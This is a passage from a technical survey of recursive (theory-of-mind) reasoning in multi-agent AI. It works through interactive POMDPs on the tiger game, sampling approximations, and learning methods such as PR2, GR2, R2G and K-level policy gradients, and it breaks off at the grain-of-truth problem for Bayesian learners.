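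First, i works out what j did. With a belief of 0.5, j would get an average reward of −45 for opening a door, so j listened. Second, since nobody opened a door, the tiger stayed where it was. Third, j also heard a growl, and now believes the tiger is on the left with probability 0.85 or 0.15, depending on which side the growl came from. If the tiger is on the left, j heard it there with probability 0.85, so the probability that the tiger is on the left and j's belief is 0.85 is 0.5 × 0.85 = 0.425. The probabilities of the other three combinations follow in the same way. Fourth, i multiplies each of the four by the probability of the growl that i heard, which is 0.85 if the tiger is on the left and 0.15 if it is on the right. The silence is equally likely in all four cases, so it cancels out.

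| Tiger | j's probability for left | Before i's observation | After i's observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.85 | 0.425 | 0.7225 |
| Left | 0.15 | 0.075 | 0.1275 |
| Right | 0.85 | 0.075 | 0.0225 |
| Right | 0.15 | 0.425 | 0.1275 |

Adding the first two rows gives i's probability that the tiger is on the left, 0.85, which i could have found without considering j. Adding the first and third gives 0.745, the probability that j also leans left, which has no equivalent in an ordinary POMDP.

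The second number matters one step later. At 0.85, j will listen again, because opening the right door would still lose 6.5 on average. A second growl from the same side raises j's belief to about 0.97, past the 0.9 at which an agent with one step left opens a door. If i has also heard two growls from the left, it can calculate that j's belief is 0.97 with probability 0.70, 0.5 with probability 0.255, and 0.03 with probability 0.04. So i should expect a j with one step left to open a door about three times in four. If j does, the tiger will move at random and i's two growls will no longer indicate where it is, which gives i a reason to open the right door now.

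j reaches 0.97 if it ignores the chance that i has already opened a door. If j instead treats i's actions as noise, it trusts old growls less. Two growls raise its belief to 0.95 if it thinks each door opens with probability 0.1 per turn, but only to 0.901, barely enough to open a door, if it thinks i chooses among its three actions at random. A slightly different assumption at level 0 could therefore reverse i's prediction.

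Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi compare a level-1 agent, i, with one that treats the other agent, j, as noise, when neither starts with any information about what j believes. With one step left, the two do equally well. This is because i, considering every value of j's belief equally likely, expects that belief to be above 0.9 with probability 0.1 and below 0.1 with probability 0.1, and the noise model gives the same probabilities for j opening each door. With two steps left, the level-1 agent does better because it knows that j will behave differently as j's time runs out. With three, it also gains from tracking j's beliefs. After one growl on the left and no creak, it predicts that j will listen with probability 0.966, open the right door with probability 0.025 and open the left with probability 0.009, while the noise model still predicts 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1.

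Creaks also become useful, because i can infer from one that j has probably opened a door, that the tiger has moved, and that j must start again and so will leave the doors alone for the next two steps. Two growls from the same side are then enough for i to open the other door, even if i initially believed fairly strongly that the tiger was behind it. These gains are expected values calculated within i's own model, so they measure the benefit of modelling j when j really is the level-0 planner that i assumes.

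### The case against equilibrium

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi offer their framework as a complement to equilibrium theory, which they consider insufficient for choosing an agent's actions for two reasons. The first is non-uniqueness, since the theory does not specify which of several equilibria an agent should aim for. The second is what they call incompleteness, since an equilibrium does not specify what an agent should do if it believes the others will depart from it. An interactive POMDP agent uses all its evidence to predict what the others will do and responds optimally to that prediction, whether or not the predicted behaviour is part of an equilibrium.

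Hoang and Low (2013), who study faster planning methods in *Towards Practical Planning to Predict and Exploit Intentions*, add that equilibrium methods assume agents will not agree to depart from the equilibrium together, though people often do.

The objections are fair, but the interactive POMDP also has a selection problem. The designer must choose a level, a level-0 model and a prior over the other agent's models instead of an equilibrium. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi list the choice of prior as an open question and mention one candidate, which would favour models that a short program can describe. Two agents with different priors can misjudge each other even if each plans optimally given its own prior.

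Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi concede that a finite-level agent may fail to predict a more sophisticated opponent. An agent at level 2 considers only opponents at levels 0 and 1. If two level-2 agents meet, each is wrong about the other, and the same problem arises if both are at level 3. To be optimal against every opponent, an agent would have to model the other agent's model of itself, and so on without limit. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi compare this impossibility to Gödel's incompleteness theorem and to the proof that the halting problem is undecidable, meaning that no program can decide for every program whether it will ever stop. They left open whether agents like theirs would settle into an equilibrium, and Bayesian learners with reasonable-looking priors can fail to do so.

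### What each level costs

To predict j, a level-1 agent must solve a POMDP for every model of j that it considers. A level-2 agent must solve a level-1 problem for every model, and each of those contains level-0 problems. If the agents consider at most M models at each level, a level-l agent has to solve on the order of M^l POMDPs. That is about 1,000 POMDPs at level 3 with 10 models per level, and about a million at level 2 with 1,000 models per level.

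Each of these problems is hard on its own. Solving a POMDP over a finite number of steps is PSPACE-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as any problem solvable with memory that grows polynomially with the problem's size. No known algorithm solves all such problems quickly. With an unlimited number of steps, the problem is undecidable, so no algorithm can find the exact answer in every case, although value iteration can approach it.

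M is also a limit that the designer has to impose. In the tiger game, j's level-0 belief can be any number between 0 and 1, so there are infinitely many models even when i knows j's frame. A level-1 belief is a pair of curves over that interval, one for each position of the tiger. A level-2 belief is a probability distribution over such pairs, and because the curves can have any shape, no fixed set of parameters can describe them all. *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz, 2009) proves that a computable belief at level 2 or above must assign no probability to some lower-level beliefs, unless the designer restricts the complexity of those lower-level beliefs.

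Hoang and Low divide the difficulty of solving interactive POMDPs into three "curses". The curse of dimensionality is the size of the space of beliefs about beliefs. The curse of history is that the number of possible futures grows with each step of planning. An agent in the two-agent tiger game has 3 actions and 6 possible observations, so it may reach 18 beliefs after one step, 324 after two and more than 100,000 after four. The curse of nested reasoning makes the other two worse, because an agent must face them again for every model at every level below its own.

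### Sampling nested beliefs

Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz address the first curse by sampling. An ordinary *particle filter* represents a belief by a set of guesses, or particles. If 85 of 100 particles have the tiger on the left, the belief that it is there is 0.85. After each action, the program moves every particle forward according to the transition function, weights it by how well it explains the new observation, and draws a new set in proportion to the weights, so that unlikely guesses tend to be dropped and likely ones duplicated.

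In the *interactive particle filter*, each particle pairs a physical state with a model of j, and above level 1 the belief in that model is itself a set of particles. To update a particle, the filter solves j's problem, samples one of j's best actions and samples the new physical state. It then copies the particle once for each observation j might have received and updates j's belief in each copy, calling itself one level down where necessary. Each copy's weight is the probability of j's observation times the probability of i's. In the tiger game, a particle in which the tiger is on the left and j heard a growl from the left gets a weight of 0.85 × 0.765 = 0.65, where 0.765 is the probability that i hears a growl from the left and no door creak. Finally, the filter draws the original number of particles from the weighted set. As this number grows, the result converges to the exact belief.

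The filter was much faster than the available alternative, which evaluated beliefs at the points of a regular grid. With 1,000 particles or grid points, one level-1 update in the tiger game took 0.33 seconds with the filter and 85 seconds with the grid. A level-2 update took nearly 12 minutes with the filter and 77 minutes with the grid. Although the game has only two physical states, the extra level made the filter about 2,000 times slower, because each of the 1,000 particles now contained another 1,000.

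Planning requires many such updates. The table shows how long a level-1 agent took to plan in the tiger game on a 2000s desktop computer. The last column adds a second shortcut to mitigate the curse of history. At each step, the program samples a few likely observations and ignores the others.

| Steps planned | Grid | Particle filter | Particle filter with sampled observations |
|---|---|---|---|
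| 2 | 38 s | 1.4 s | 0.9 s |
| 3 | 11 min 22 s | 1 min 44 s | 15 s |
| 4 | out of memory | 19 min 17 s | 2 min 53 s |
| 5 | out of memory | out of memory | 4 min 13 s |

With sampled observations, the program could plan seven steps ahead in just under 12 minutes. In the largest test problem, which had 36 physical states, an unmanned aircraft searched a 3 × 3 grid of sectors for a person who might move to avoid it. The aircraft received unreliable reports of which row the person was in. Planning three steps ahead at level 1 took about 20 minutes, and planning four took two hours. Sampling observations helped little here because the aircraft had only three possible observations.

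In the small problems, the average reward approached the optimum as the number of particles grew, at both level 1 and level 2. The aircraft problem was too large to solve exactly, but its rewards stopped improving at about 1,000 particles, which Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz take as a sign that they were near the optimum. They also derive a loose error bound for level 1. For three steps of the tiger game with 1,000 particles, it allows a loss of 77.6, while the largest loss they observed was 2.8. They found no useful bound for level 2, where a small error in j's estimated belief can completely change j's predicted action. In all these tests, they drew j's starting belief from i's prior and computed j's policy with the same algorithm, so the results measure the quality of the approximation but don't show how well the agent would do against a different kind of opponent.

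A related approach adapts a tree-search method that already works well for single-agent POMDPs. The method simulates many random futures from the current belief and concentrates on the promising ones. *Monte Carlo Planning method estimates planning horizons during interactive social exchange* (2015), which fits interactive POMDPs to human play, finds that the method can handle substantial planning horizons. The program still has to calculate belief updates explicitly because the simulated partner must be able to learn.

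### Simplifying the other agent

Hoang and Low argue that it may be better to solve a simpler problem well than to approximate the full one coarsely. In their *I-POMDP Lite*, i still observes the world imperfectly but assumes that j sees the physical state perfectly and thinks i does too. In i's model, j therefore needs no beliefs about hidden states, and i can describe j's behaviour at each level with a single policy. As in a cognitive hierarchy, i predicts a mixture of j's policies at all lower levels, weighted equally unless i has better information.

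This removes the exponential growth. A program can calculate one policy per agent per level and reuse it, so the computation needed to predict j grows only in proportion to the depth of reasoning and the number of steps. Hoang and Low prove that when the agents' observations and the effects of their actions are nearly certain, the values that j assigns to its actions at level 0 are close to those it would calculate with proper beliefs. They report that their policies performed better and more robustly than earlier algorithms in a series of games with much larger state spaces.

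The assumption does not fit the tiger game. An agent that could see the tiger would open the other door immediately, so agent i would expect j to open a door on the first move, but a j that could only hear the tiger would listen first. The simplification is therefore most reliable when the other agent has little to find out.

### Learning to guess well

*Neural Amortized Inference for Nested Multi-agent Reasoning* (Jha, Le and colleagues, 2023) keeps the nested beliefs but uses neural networks to choose which hypotheses to examine. The inference is "amortised" because some of the work is done in advance. The researchers simulate many interactions and train a network at each level to estimate an agent's goal from its actions. Training starts at level 0 and moves up, so each level can use the networks below it. When the program is later given a new interaction, it samples a few hypotheses from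 the networks and checks them with the interactive POMDP. Each hypothesis is weighted by the joint probability of the hypothesis and the observations under the full model, divided by the probability with which the network proposed it. The weighting corrects for many of the network's errors, provided that the right hypothesis is among those sampled.

Their first test uses a 20 × 20 grid with ten coloured blocks. Alice wants to put two particular blocks together, and Bob wants either to help or to hinder her, but neither knows the other's goal. An observer watches and must infer Bob's goal. Bob's moves depend on his guess about Alice's goal, so the observer must also infer what Bob believes about Alice, which is level-2 reasoning. Alice has 45 possible goals and Bob has 2, which makes 90 combinations.

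Exact inference examines all 90 hypotheses, while the amortised method was about as accurate with 6. The network that guessed Alice's goal was right only about 17 percent of the time, but random guessing would be right about 2 percent of the time, and the improvement was enough to keep good hypotheses in the sample. Accuracy fell sharply when random proposals replaced the network's. A network trained to predict Bob's goal directly, without nested reasoning, also did poorly.

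In the second test, three simulated cars meet at a junction, and other cars and buildings block part of each driver's view. The program has to predict what a driver will do next, such as honk after inferring that another driver has not seen a nearby car. Using 9 samples worked about as well as using the 72 needed for exact inference. The method kept its advantage over the alternatives when the researchers added a fourth car or made one driver inattentive, although it had trained only on three attentive drivers. The network without nested reasoning never correctly predicted a honk.

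In both tests, an observer makes inferences about agents with simple, fast planners, which is a smaller task than finding an optimal plan in a nested problem. The simulated agents also reason as the method assumes. The results therefore show that a good proposal network can save most of the computation at level 2, but not that real drivers think this way. Jha and colleagues expect their method to work at higher levels but have not tested it there.

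### What is feasible now

Recent planners handle larger settings mainly by keeping the other agents simple. *Single-Agent Planning in a Multi-Agent System* (2025) describes a planner that models the other agents' types while it navigates a map. In the smallest case, a 3 × 3 map with one other agent, a planner that solved the full POMDP needed 5 steps to finish. One that assumed its uncertainty would disappear after the next move needed 6, and two that used an ordinary Markov decision process, which has no hidden states, needed 7. For large, crowded maps, the framework uses tree search, and the other agents follow shortest paths, ignoring everyone else. The planner therefore has to predict many agents that do not predict its moves.

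*Theory of Mind Using Active Inference* (2025) builds the recursion into the search. The planning agent first expands the other agent's likely policies, given what the planner thinks the other believes, and then expands its own policies and the observations that might follow. The tree alternates between the two agents at each step ahead, so searching deeper requires more computation, a problem similar to the curse of history.

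*A formal definition and meta-model for a machine theory of mind* (2026) presents interactive POMDPs as the way to represent higher levels of reasoning when a program infers other agents' goals from their behaviour. It mentions some attempts to build recursive reasoning into language models, but describes this as still an open challenge because researchers cannot easily see how such models reach their answers.

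An agent can therefore plan with full nested beliefs at level 1 if the world has a few dozen states and the agent looks only a few steps ahead. Level-2 inference is practical in richer settings if there are perhaps a hundred hypotheses to consider and simulating the lower-level agents takes little compute. Computers are now far faster than those Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz used for their tests, but the extra speed allows little extra depth. If an agent considers 1,000 models at each level, a computer 1,000 times as fast can add one level in the same time.

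## Recursive reasoning in multi-agent reinforcement learning

An agent in an interactive POMDP plans with a known model of its environment, whereas a reinforcement learning agent starts without one. It tries actions, collects rewards and shifts its policy toward the actions that earned the most reward. In multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL), several agents do this in the same environment, so each agent's opponents keep changing while it learns about them. The simplest learners ignore this problem by treating the other agents as part of the environment. They follow the gradient of their own expected reward, which is the direction in which a small change of policy raises that reward fastest.

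Two such learners can circle an equilibrium without ever reaching it. The following game is a common illustration. The row player's payoff comes first.

| | Column plays 1 | Column plays 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays 1 | 0, 3 | 3, 2 |
| Row plays 2 | 1, 0 | 2, 1 |

The row player wants the two numbers to differ and the column player wants them to match, so the best responses cycle, as in matching pennies. Let α be the probability that the row player picks 1, and β the probability that the column player does. The row player's gradient is 1 − 2β and the column player's is 2α − 1, and the only equilibrium is (0.5, 0.5). Suppose α is 0.7 and β is 0.5. The column player raises β, which gives the row player a reason to lower α. Once α falls below 0.5, the column player starts to lower β, and once β falls below 0.5, the row player raises α again. With infinitely small steps, the pair moves in a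 circle around the equilibrium. With a step size of 0.1, each update increases the pair's distance from the equilibrium by about 2 percent.

Wen, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Probabilistic Recursive Reasoning for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, attribute the circling to learners that take the other agent's policy as given. In their method, PR2, an agent estimates how the others would react to an action before judging how good that action is. They stopped at one level of recursion, partly because experiments suggest that people average one or two levels.

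### How PR2 works

Let s be the state, a_i the action of agent i and a_-i the actions of all the others. Most MARL algorithms treat the agents' choices as independent once the state is known, so the probability of a joint action is π(a_i | s) · π(a_-i | s). PR2 factors it differently:

π(a_i, a_-i | s) = π(a_i | s) · π(a_-i | s, a_i)

The second factor is the opponents' *conditional policy*, the probability of their actions given the state and agent i's own action. Agent i doesn't know this policy, so it learns an approximation, ρ(a_-i | s, a_i). Training repeats four steps.

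1. All the agents act. Agent i records the states, everyone's actions and its own rewards, but it cannot see the others' policies or rewards.
2. From this record it estimates Q(s, a_i, a_-i), the total discounted reward it can expect after each joint action.
3. It fits ρ to these estimates.
4. It values each of its own actions by averaging Q over the responses that ρ predicts, and shifts its policy toward the actions with higher values.

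The third step uses variational inference, a technique that replaces an unknown distribution with the closest member of a family that is easier to handle. The target here is a distribution over whole courses of play in which a course becomes exponentially more likely the more reward it brings agent i. The closest match is

ρ(a_-i | s, a_i) = e^(Q(s, a_i, a_-i)) / Σ e^(Q(s, a_i, b)),

where the sum runs over every joint action b that the others could take. This is a logit response with a precision of 1, except that the payoffs in it belong to agent i and not to the opponents who are supposed to be responding.

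Wen and colleagues built two versions. PR2-Q stores values in tables, for games with few actions. PR2-AC, for continuous actions, uses neural networks for the policy and the values, and another network to draw samples from ρ.

### What PR2 achieved

In the 2 × 2 game, gradient ascent went round the equilibrium, while PR2-Q settled at (0.5, 0.5).

The next test was a cooperative game in which two agents each choose a number between −10 and 10 and both receive the larger of f₁ and f₂:

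f₁ = −0.8 · [((a₁ + 5)/3)² + ((a₂ + 5)/3)²]

f₂ = 10 − (a₁ − 5)² − (a₂ − 5)²

The rewards form a broad hill with a peak of 0 at (−5, −5) and a narrow one with a peak of 10 at (5, 5). Learning starts near (0, 0). An agent that expects its partner to stay at 0 would get −2.2 by moving to −5 and −11.1 by moving to 5, so it heads for the lower peak. An agent that expects its partner to follow would get 0 by moving to −5 and 10 by moving to 5, so it heads for the higher peak. PR2-AC found the higher peak. The other algorithms ended on the lower one, though multi-agent soft Q-learning had a small chance of finding the higher one.

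This success depended on the partner. When Wen and colleagues paired a PR2-AC agent with each of four other learners, no pair reached the higher peak. Two pairs settled on the lower peak and two reached neither.

The last tests used the Particle World, a set of simple tasks in which simulated agents move around a plane. In cooperative navigation, three agents must cover three landmarks without colliding, and PR2-AC scored highest. In the three competitive tasks, it beat independent learners, soft Q-learning and a learner with an added module for predicting opponents, but lost to MADDPG, an algorithm in which each agent's value estimates use every agent's policy during training. PR2-AC did worst on physical deception, where two agents must reach one of two landmarks without revealing to an adversary which one is the target.

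Wen and colleagues suggest that MADDPG had an unfair advantage. Its value estimates had access to the PR2 agents' exact policies, so it had learned their deceptive strategy before the test, while the PR2 agents had no such access to MADDPG's policies. That may be right, but the result could also have arisen because PR2 predicts an adversary's behaviour from PR2's own rewards, which are a poor guide when the adversary has opposing goals.

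### Responding to an action that nobody can see

In the matrix game and the two-peak game, the players move simultaneously, so the others cannot see a_i when they choose a_-i. If the players also randomise independently, agent i's action carries no information about theirs, and the true conditional policy is π(a_-i | s). PR2's factorisation is still valid, as it is for any joint distribution, but conditioning on a_i adds nothing. A ρ that changes with a_i is therefore either wrong about the current round or a model of something other than the current round.

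Wen and colleagues describe ρ as agent i's belief about what the opponents would do if they knew its action. In the appendix to their later paper on deeper recursion, they add that this means only that agents with a shared reward can reasonably be expected to coordinate, not that the agent can control the others. A third interpretation, which later work on this family of algorithms makes explicit, treats the opponents' response as a step of learning. If agent i repeatedly takes an action, the opponents will adapt over the following rounds, and the value of repeating it depends on how they adapt. This interpretation makes good sense during training, when the same agents meet thousands of times, but less sense for an agent that meets a stranger once.

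The use of a player's own payoffs in ρ is harder to defend. In the 2 × 2 game, the row player gets 0 or 3 from action 1 and 1 or 2 from action 2. With these payoffs in the formula, the row player predicts a 0.95 probability that the column player will answer action 1 with action 2. Action 1 then seems to be worth 2.86 and action 2 only 1.73. The same calculation leads the column player to favour action 1 too, and if both players choose it, the row player gets 0.

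So the formula, taken literally, doesn't lead to the equilibrium that PR2-Q reached. The appendix to the PR2 paper also gives a simpler estimate of ρ for small games, in which the agent counts how often each response accompanied each of its own actions. This estimate tracks the column player's actual play and can correct itself, but it is a forecast from past behaviour, close to fictitious play, and involves no reasoning about the opponent's aims.

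Wen and colleagues also prove that PR2's value estimates converge when every agent uses the method, provided the game is symmetric and has exactly one equilibrium. That equilibrium must either give the agents the most that any joint policy could, or be a saddle point, the kind of equilibrium found in games of pure conflict. The first two test games don't meet these conditions. The 2 × 2 game is not symmetric, because one player wants to match and the other to differ, and the two-peak game has two equilibria. The estimates in the proof include a soft maximum over the opponents' future actions, which amounts to assuming that the opponents will mostly do what suits agent i.

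### GR2: more levels

*Modelling Bounded Rationality in Multi-Agent Interactions by Generalized Recursive Reasoning* (Wen, Yang and Wang, 2019) extended the method to any depth of reasoning, to prepare learners for opponents of varying sophistication. The extended method, GR2, has two forms, corresponding to the level-k and cognitive hierarchy models.

In the level-k form, GR2-L, level 0 chooses at random. To act at level k, an agent imagines an action of its own at level k − 2, predicts the opponents' response to it at level k − 1, and responds to that:

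π_k(a | s) ∝ Σ π_k(a | s, b) · ρ_(k−1)(b | s, c) · π_(k−2)(c | s)

The sum runs over the agent's imagined actions c and the opponents' responses b. The policy at level k − 2 expands in the same way until the chain reaches level 0. In the mixture form, GR2-M, the agent weights all levels by a Poisson distribution. Wen and colleagues set its mean to 1.5, which worked best in their navigation task and is also the value Camerer and colleagues suggest for people.

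Averaging over every imagined action would take too much computation at high levels, so the program follows a single typical action at each imagined step and randomises only at the top. Every second level uses the same networks, so a deeper agent makes more passes through them but has no more parameters. An additional training term encourages each level's response to improve on the one two levels below. This term made a large difference to performance in the beauty contest.

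Wen and colleagues prove two main results. The first is that the chain of imagined actions, treated as a game tree, has a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which every choice is optimal given the player's beliefs and the beliefs follow Bayes's rule. This holds for any assumed mix of reasoning levels, but the theorem doesn't ensure that the assumed mix matches the opponents an agent actually meets.

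The second result concerns the circling. It applies to games with two players, two actions each, and an equilibrium in which both randomise. Suppose that the row player in the 2 × 2 game responds to where the column player is heading and not to where it is now. The row player then replaces β with β + ζ(2α − 1), where ζ is the size of the anticipated step, and its gradient becomes

1 − 2β − 2ζ(2α − 1).

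The last term pulls α back toward 0.5. If both players look ahead with ζ = 0.1, each cycle around the equilibrium ends at about 28 percent of its starting distance from the equilibrium. Level 2 pulls inward exactly as strongly as level 1, and higher levels also converge if ζ is small enough.

The proof explains well why anticipation helps, but its row player predicts the column player's step from the *column player's* payoffs, whereas GR2, like PR2, fits its opponent model to the agent's own values. If each player in the proof instead expected a move in its favour from the other, the new term would change sign and the pair would spiral outward.

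### Results by level

In the beauty contest, GR2's version of the guessing game, an agent's reward depends on how far its guess is from the target, with no fixed prize for the winner. The table shows the numbers that agents settled on when they trained with other agents of the same type.

| Algorithm | p = 0.7, 2 players | p = 0.7, 10 players | p = 1.1, 10 players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 0 | 0 | 100 |
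| GR2-L, level 3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 99.0 |
| GR2-L, level 2 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 94.2 |
| GR2-L, level 1 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 92.2 |
| PR2 | 4.4 | 9.8 | 64.0 |
| Multi-agent soft Q-learning | 8.3 | 8.7 | 87.5 |
| MADDPG | 10.6 | 18.1 | 68.2 |
| Independent learners | 18.6 | 30.2 | 52.2 |

Level 1 accounts for almost all of the improvement, and levels 2 and 3 matter only when the multiplier is above 1. Wen and colleagues also classify PR2 as level 1, yet it finishes much further from the equilibrium than level-1 GR2 in every column. They note that level-1 GR2 responds to a level-0 opponent, while PR2 starts from an opponent that is already responding. By that account, PR2 reasons at least as deeply as level-1 GR2, so depth cannot explain why GR2 did better. The additional training term and other implementation details are more likely causes.

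Agents did worse with a fourth level of reasoning, failing to converge in both versions of the contest that Wen and colleagues tried. Wen and colleagues attribute this to the greater variance of a longer chain and to compounding errors, since a level-4 agent applies its approximate opponent model twice.

The contest is also an odd test of a method for dealing with limited reasoners. The paper argues that always naming 0 would be unwise because most people don't, yet it counts approaching 0 as success. A round-robin against six other algorithms is closer to the stated aim, and GR2-M had the best results there, but the opponents were trained programs, not people.

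In the 2 × 2 game, GR2-L reached the equilibrium at every level tested, and did so faster at higher levels. Another test was a stag hunt, in which two hunters get 4 each for cooperating and 2 each for playing safe. If only one cooperates, that player gets 1 and the other gets 3. Against a partner who chooses at random, both actions are worth 2.5. The fitted opponent model predicts that a cooperator's partner will cooperate with probability 0.95, which makes cooperating worth 3.86 and playing safe 2.73. GR2 and PR2 both learned to cooperate, while learners without recursive reasoning got stuck in the safe equilibrium or somewhere in between. The same optimism misleads the row player in the 2 × 2 game, but it helps here, at least when the partner shares it.

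In two-agent cooperative navigation, GR2 outperformed the alternatives both when paired with a copy of itself and, on average, when paired with ten other algorithms. Every algorithm scored higher with a copy of itself than with other algorithms.

### The Recursive Reasoning Graph

Ma, Isele and colleagues (2022), in *Recursive Reasoning Graph for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, object that PR2 assumes every agent has the same reward, which limits it to fully cooperative games. Their algorithm, R2G, gives each agent an opponent model based on the opponent's own rewards, which is possible because R2G trains the agents together and has access to all their value estimates. For each agent, an extra network called a central actor learns that agent's best response to any actions by the others.

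In R2G, the agents' current policies serve as level 0, so the designer needs no separate assumption about non-strategic play. The program draws an action for every agent from these policies and passes it to the other agents' central actors, which return the level-1 responses. It then evaluates each agent's action against the others' responses and uses the result to update that agent's policy. After training, the agents act from their policies without recursive reasoning.

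Ma and colleagues tested R2G in a zero-sum game. Two agents choose numbers between −1 and 1, and the first receives 100·a₁·a₂ while the second loses the same amount. If each responds only to the other's current choice, both keep jumping between −1 and 1. If the first agent uses R2G and considers 0.5, it predicts that its opponent will answer with −1, for a loss of 50. It predicts a loss for every choice except 0. R2G converged to (0, 0), while three other algorithms oscillated and three more, including PR2, behaved chaotically. PR2's formula predicts that the opponent would answer 0.5 with a number near 1, so −1 and 1 appear to be the best choices.

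They also ran PR2 on a rescaled version of the two-peak game, where it again found the higher peak, as did R2G. These runs confirm PR2's main cooperative result and support the suspicion about its opponent model. Results in larger tasks were less clear. R2G and PR2 had the best scores in cooperative navigation, and R2G won most of its comparisons in the three competitive Particle World tasks. In RoboSumo, where two simulated robots try to push each other off a platform, R2G beat every alternative with two of the three robot bodies. With the third, a spider, it did not beat MADDPG or PR2, even though PR2 wrongly assumes that the competing robots share rewards. Ma and colleagues think that learning to move the spider at all was so hard that strategy made little difference.

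R2G can fail when a cooperative game has two equally good solutions. For example, two people approaching each other in a corridor can pass if both keep left or both keep right. But one R2G agent may settle on left and the other on right, each expecting the other to make the same choice. Ma and colleagues acknowledge this but consider exact ties very rare in practice. Their convergence proof also covers only cooperative games and one level of recursion.

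### Depth or extra computation?

A deeper learner does more calculation at every update, so it might perform better for that reason alone. R2G allows a fairly clean comparison of levels, because removing the recursion leaves a standard algorithm with the same policies and value networks. In cooperative navigation, Ma and colleagues found level 1 slightly better than level 0, and level 0 slightly better than level 2. In the competitive tasks, levels 0 and 1 generally did better than level 2, and no level was best throughout. The GR2 paper includes a corollary that higher-level strategies weakly dominate lower ones, meaning they never do worse. These results don't support the corollary, and it cannot hold against every opponent, since 33.3 is a better guess than 14.8 when everyone else is at level 0.

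Neither the GR2 nor the R2G paper compares levels at equal computing time. The failures at level 2 in R2G and level 4 in GR2 are still informative, because the deeper learners did worse despite having more computation. The small gain from level 0 to level 1 in R2G is harder to interpret, since level 1 also adds the central actors. Ma and colleagues believe one level is usually enough because the policies that serve as level 0 in each update already reflect the responses from earlier updates, so looking further ahead mainly adds noise.

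A newer algorithm applies the recursion to the updates themselves. Reddi, Tiboni and colleagues (2025), in *K-Level Policy Gradients for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, write θ_i for the parameters of agent i's policy, J_i for its expected reward and η for the step size. At each training step, the program calculates

θ_i^(k) = θ_i + η ∇J_i(θ_i, θ_-i^(k−1))

for k = 1 up to a chosen K, where θ^(0) = θ. Agent i always starts from its original parameters, but at each level it responds to a better forecast of where the others will end up. Level 1 is therefore the ordinary gradient update that GR2 calls level 0. The formula uses each agent's true objective, so the problem with PR2's opponent model does not arise, but the agents need centralised training.

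In the 2 × 2 game with a step size of 0.1, the ordinary update multiplies the distance from equilibrium by 1.020. Two levels multiply it by 0.981, three by 0.979, and infinitely many by 0.981. The second level thus turns an outward spiral into an inward one, and further levels change almost nothing. Repeating the ordinary update two or three times would use about as much computation but would move the players further from equilibrium. In this game, at least, the benefit comes from anticipating the other player and not from the additional computation.

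Reddi and colleagues prove that the levels converge to a set of mutually consistent updates if the step size is below a bound that shrinks as the number of agents grows. In the 2 × 2 game, the bound is 0.5. Under further conditions, learners that start near a local equilibrium converge to it. The researchers report better results than existing algorithms in battles from the video game StarCraft II and in the control of simulated robots. Each deeper level takes more computation but no additional play, because it reuses the experience that the original policies collected.

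Other researchers have adapted the approach to different settings. Cohen and Agmon's *Optimizing Multi-Agent Coordination via Hierarchical Graph Probabilistic Recursive Reasoning* develops a level-1 method for agents that interact only with their neighbours. MARSHAL (2026) uses self-play reinforcement learning to improve language models' reasoning in multi-agent games. *Recursive Reasoning or Statistical Extrapolation?* (2026) argues that this and similar work examines whether language models reason strategically but does not isolate the mechanism behind their choices.

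Evidence from a card game also suggests that the benefits of depth run out early. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI* (2026) examines a hierarchy of five agents, each trained with beliefs based on the policy one level below, starting from random play. For three of the conventions studied, the effect was already 47 to 55 percentage points at level 2, and levels 3 to 5 added almost nothing. All the recursion took place in training, and the finished agents play without searching ahead. For most of the conventions, human players showed a stronger effect than the agents at any level, and more depth of this kind would not explain the difference.

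## Bayesian learners and the grain-of-truth problem

All the agents described so far reason to a limited depth. The designer of a planner or a learning algorithm sets the limit in advance, and later evidence cannot raise it. An agent could instead start with a prior over the policies the others might follow, update it by Bayes's rule after every round, and play a best response to its current forecast. It would not need a preset depth limit, provided that the evidence led it to the truth.

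Whether that happens depends on the prior. A prior contains a *grain of truth* if it gives positive probability to the policies the other agents follow. Those agents also respond to forecasts of others' behavior, so the prior must cover the best responses of agents who reason the same way. The *grain-of-truth problem* is to find a reasonably large class of policies that contains the best responses to priors over that same class.

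### What a grain of truth achieves

*Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1993) studies games that the same players repeat forever. Each player knows their own payoffs, sees all past moves, discounts later payoffs, and plays a best response to their own prior over the others' policies. The players need not know each other's payoffs or share a prior. If every prior is compatible with the policies actually followed, the players' forecasts of future play become accurate, and play comes to resemble a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. A grain of truth ensures compatibility, though the exact condition is somewhat weaker.

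The forecasts improve because Bayes's rule raises the probability of the true policy whenever a move surprises the agent. Suppose the opponent follows a deterministic policy to which the agent's prior gives probability 0.001. After each move, the rule divides that policy's probability by the probability the agent had given to the move. The policy's probability therefore never falls, and it at least doubles whenever the agent had given the move a probability of one half or less. This can happen at most nine times, because a tenth doubling would take the probability from 0.001 to above 1.

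A similar bound applies if the opponent randomises between two actions. Let w be the prior probability of the true policy, p_t the true probability of the first action in round t, and q_t the agent's forecast of it. Then

E[ Σ (p_t − q_t)² ] ≤ ½ ln(1/w),

where the sum runs over all rounds. With w = 0.001, the right-hand side is 3.45, so the expected number of rounds in which the forecast is off by 0.1 or more is at most 345, however long the game lasts. A smaller w allows more errors but still only a limited number.

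If every player best responds to nearly correct forecasts, each is nearly best responding to the others' real behaviour, so play is close to an equilibrium. However, players only test their forecasts about what actually happens, and their other forecasts may be wrong. For example, someone who never defects for fear of endless retaliation will not discover that the opponent would have forgiven them. Kalai and Lehrer solve this problem by constructing an equilibrium with nearly the same course of play, in which the others would react as each player expects.

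### A class that contains its own best responses

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives an example from the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Policy π_t cooperates for t rounds or until the opponent defects, whichever comes first, and then defects forever. The policy class contains every π_t from π_0, which always defects, to π_∞, which defects only after the opponent has.

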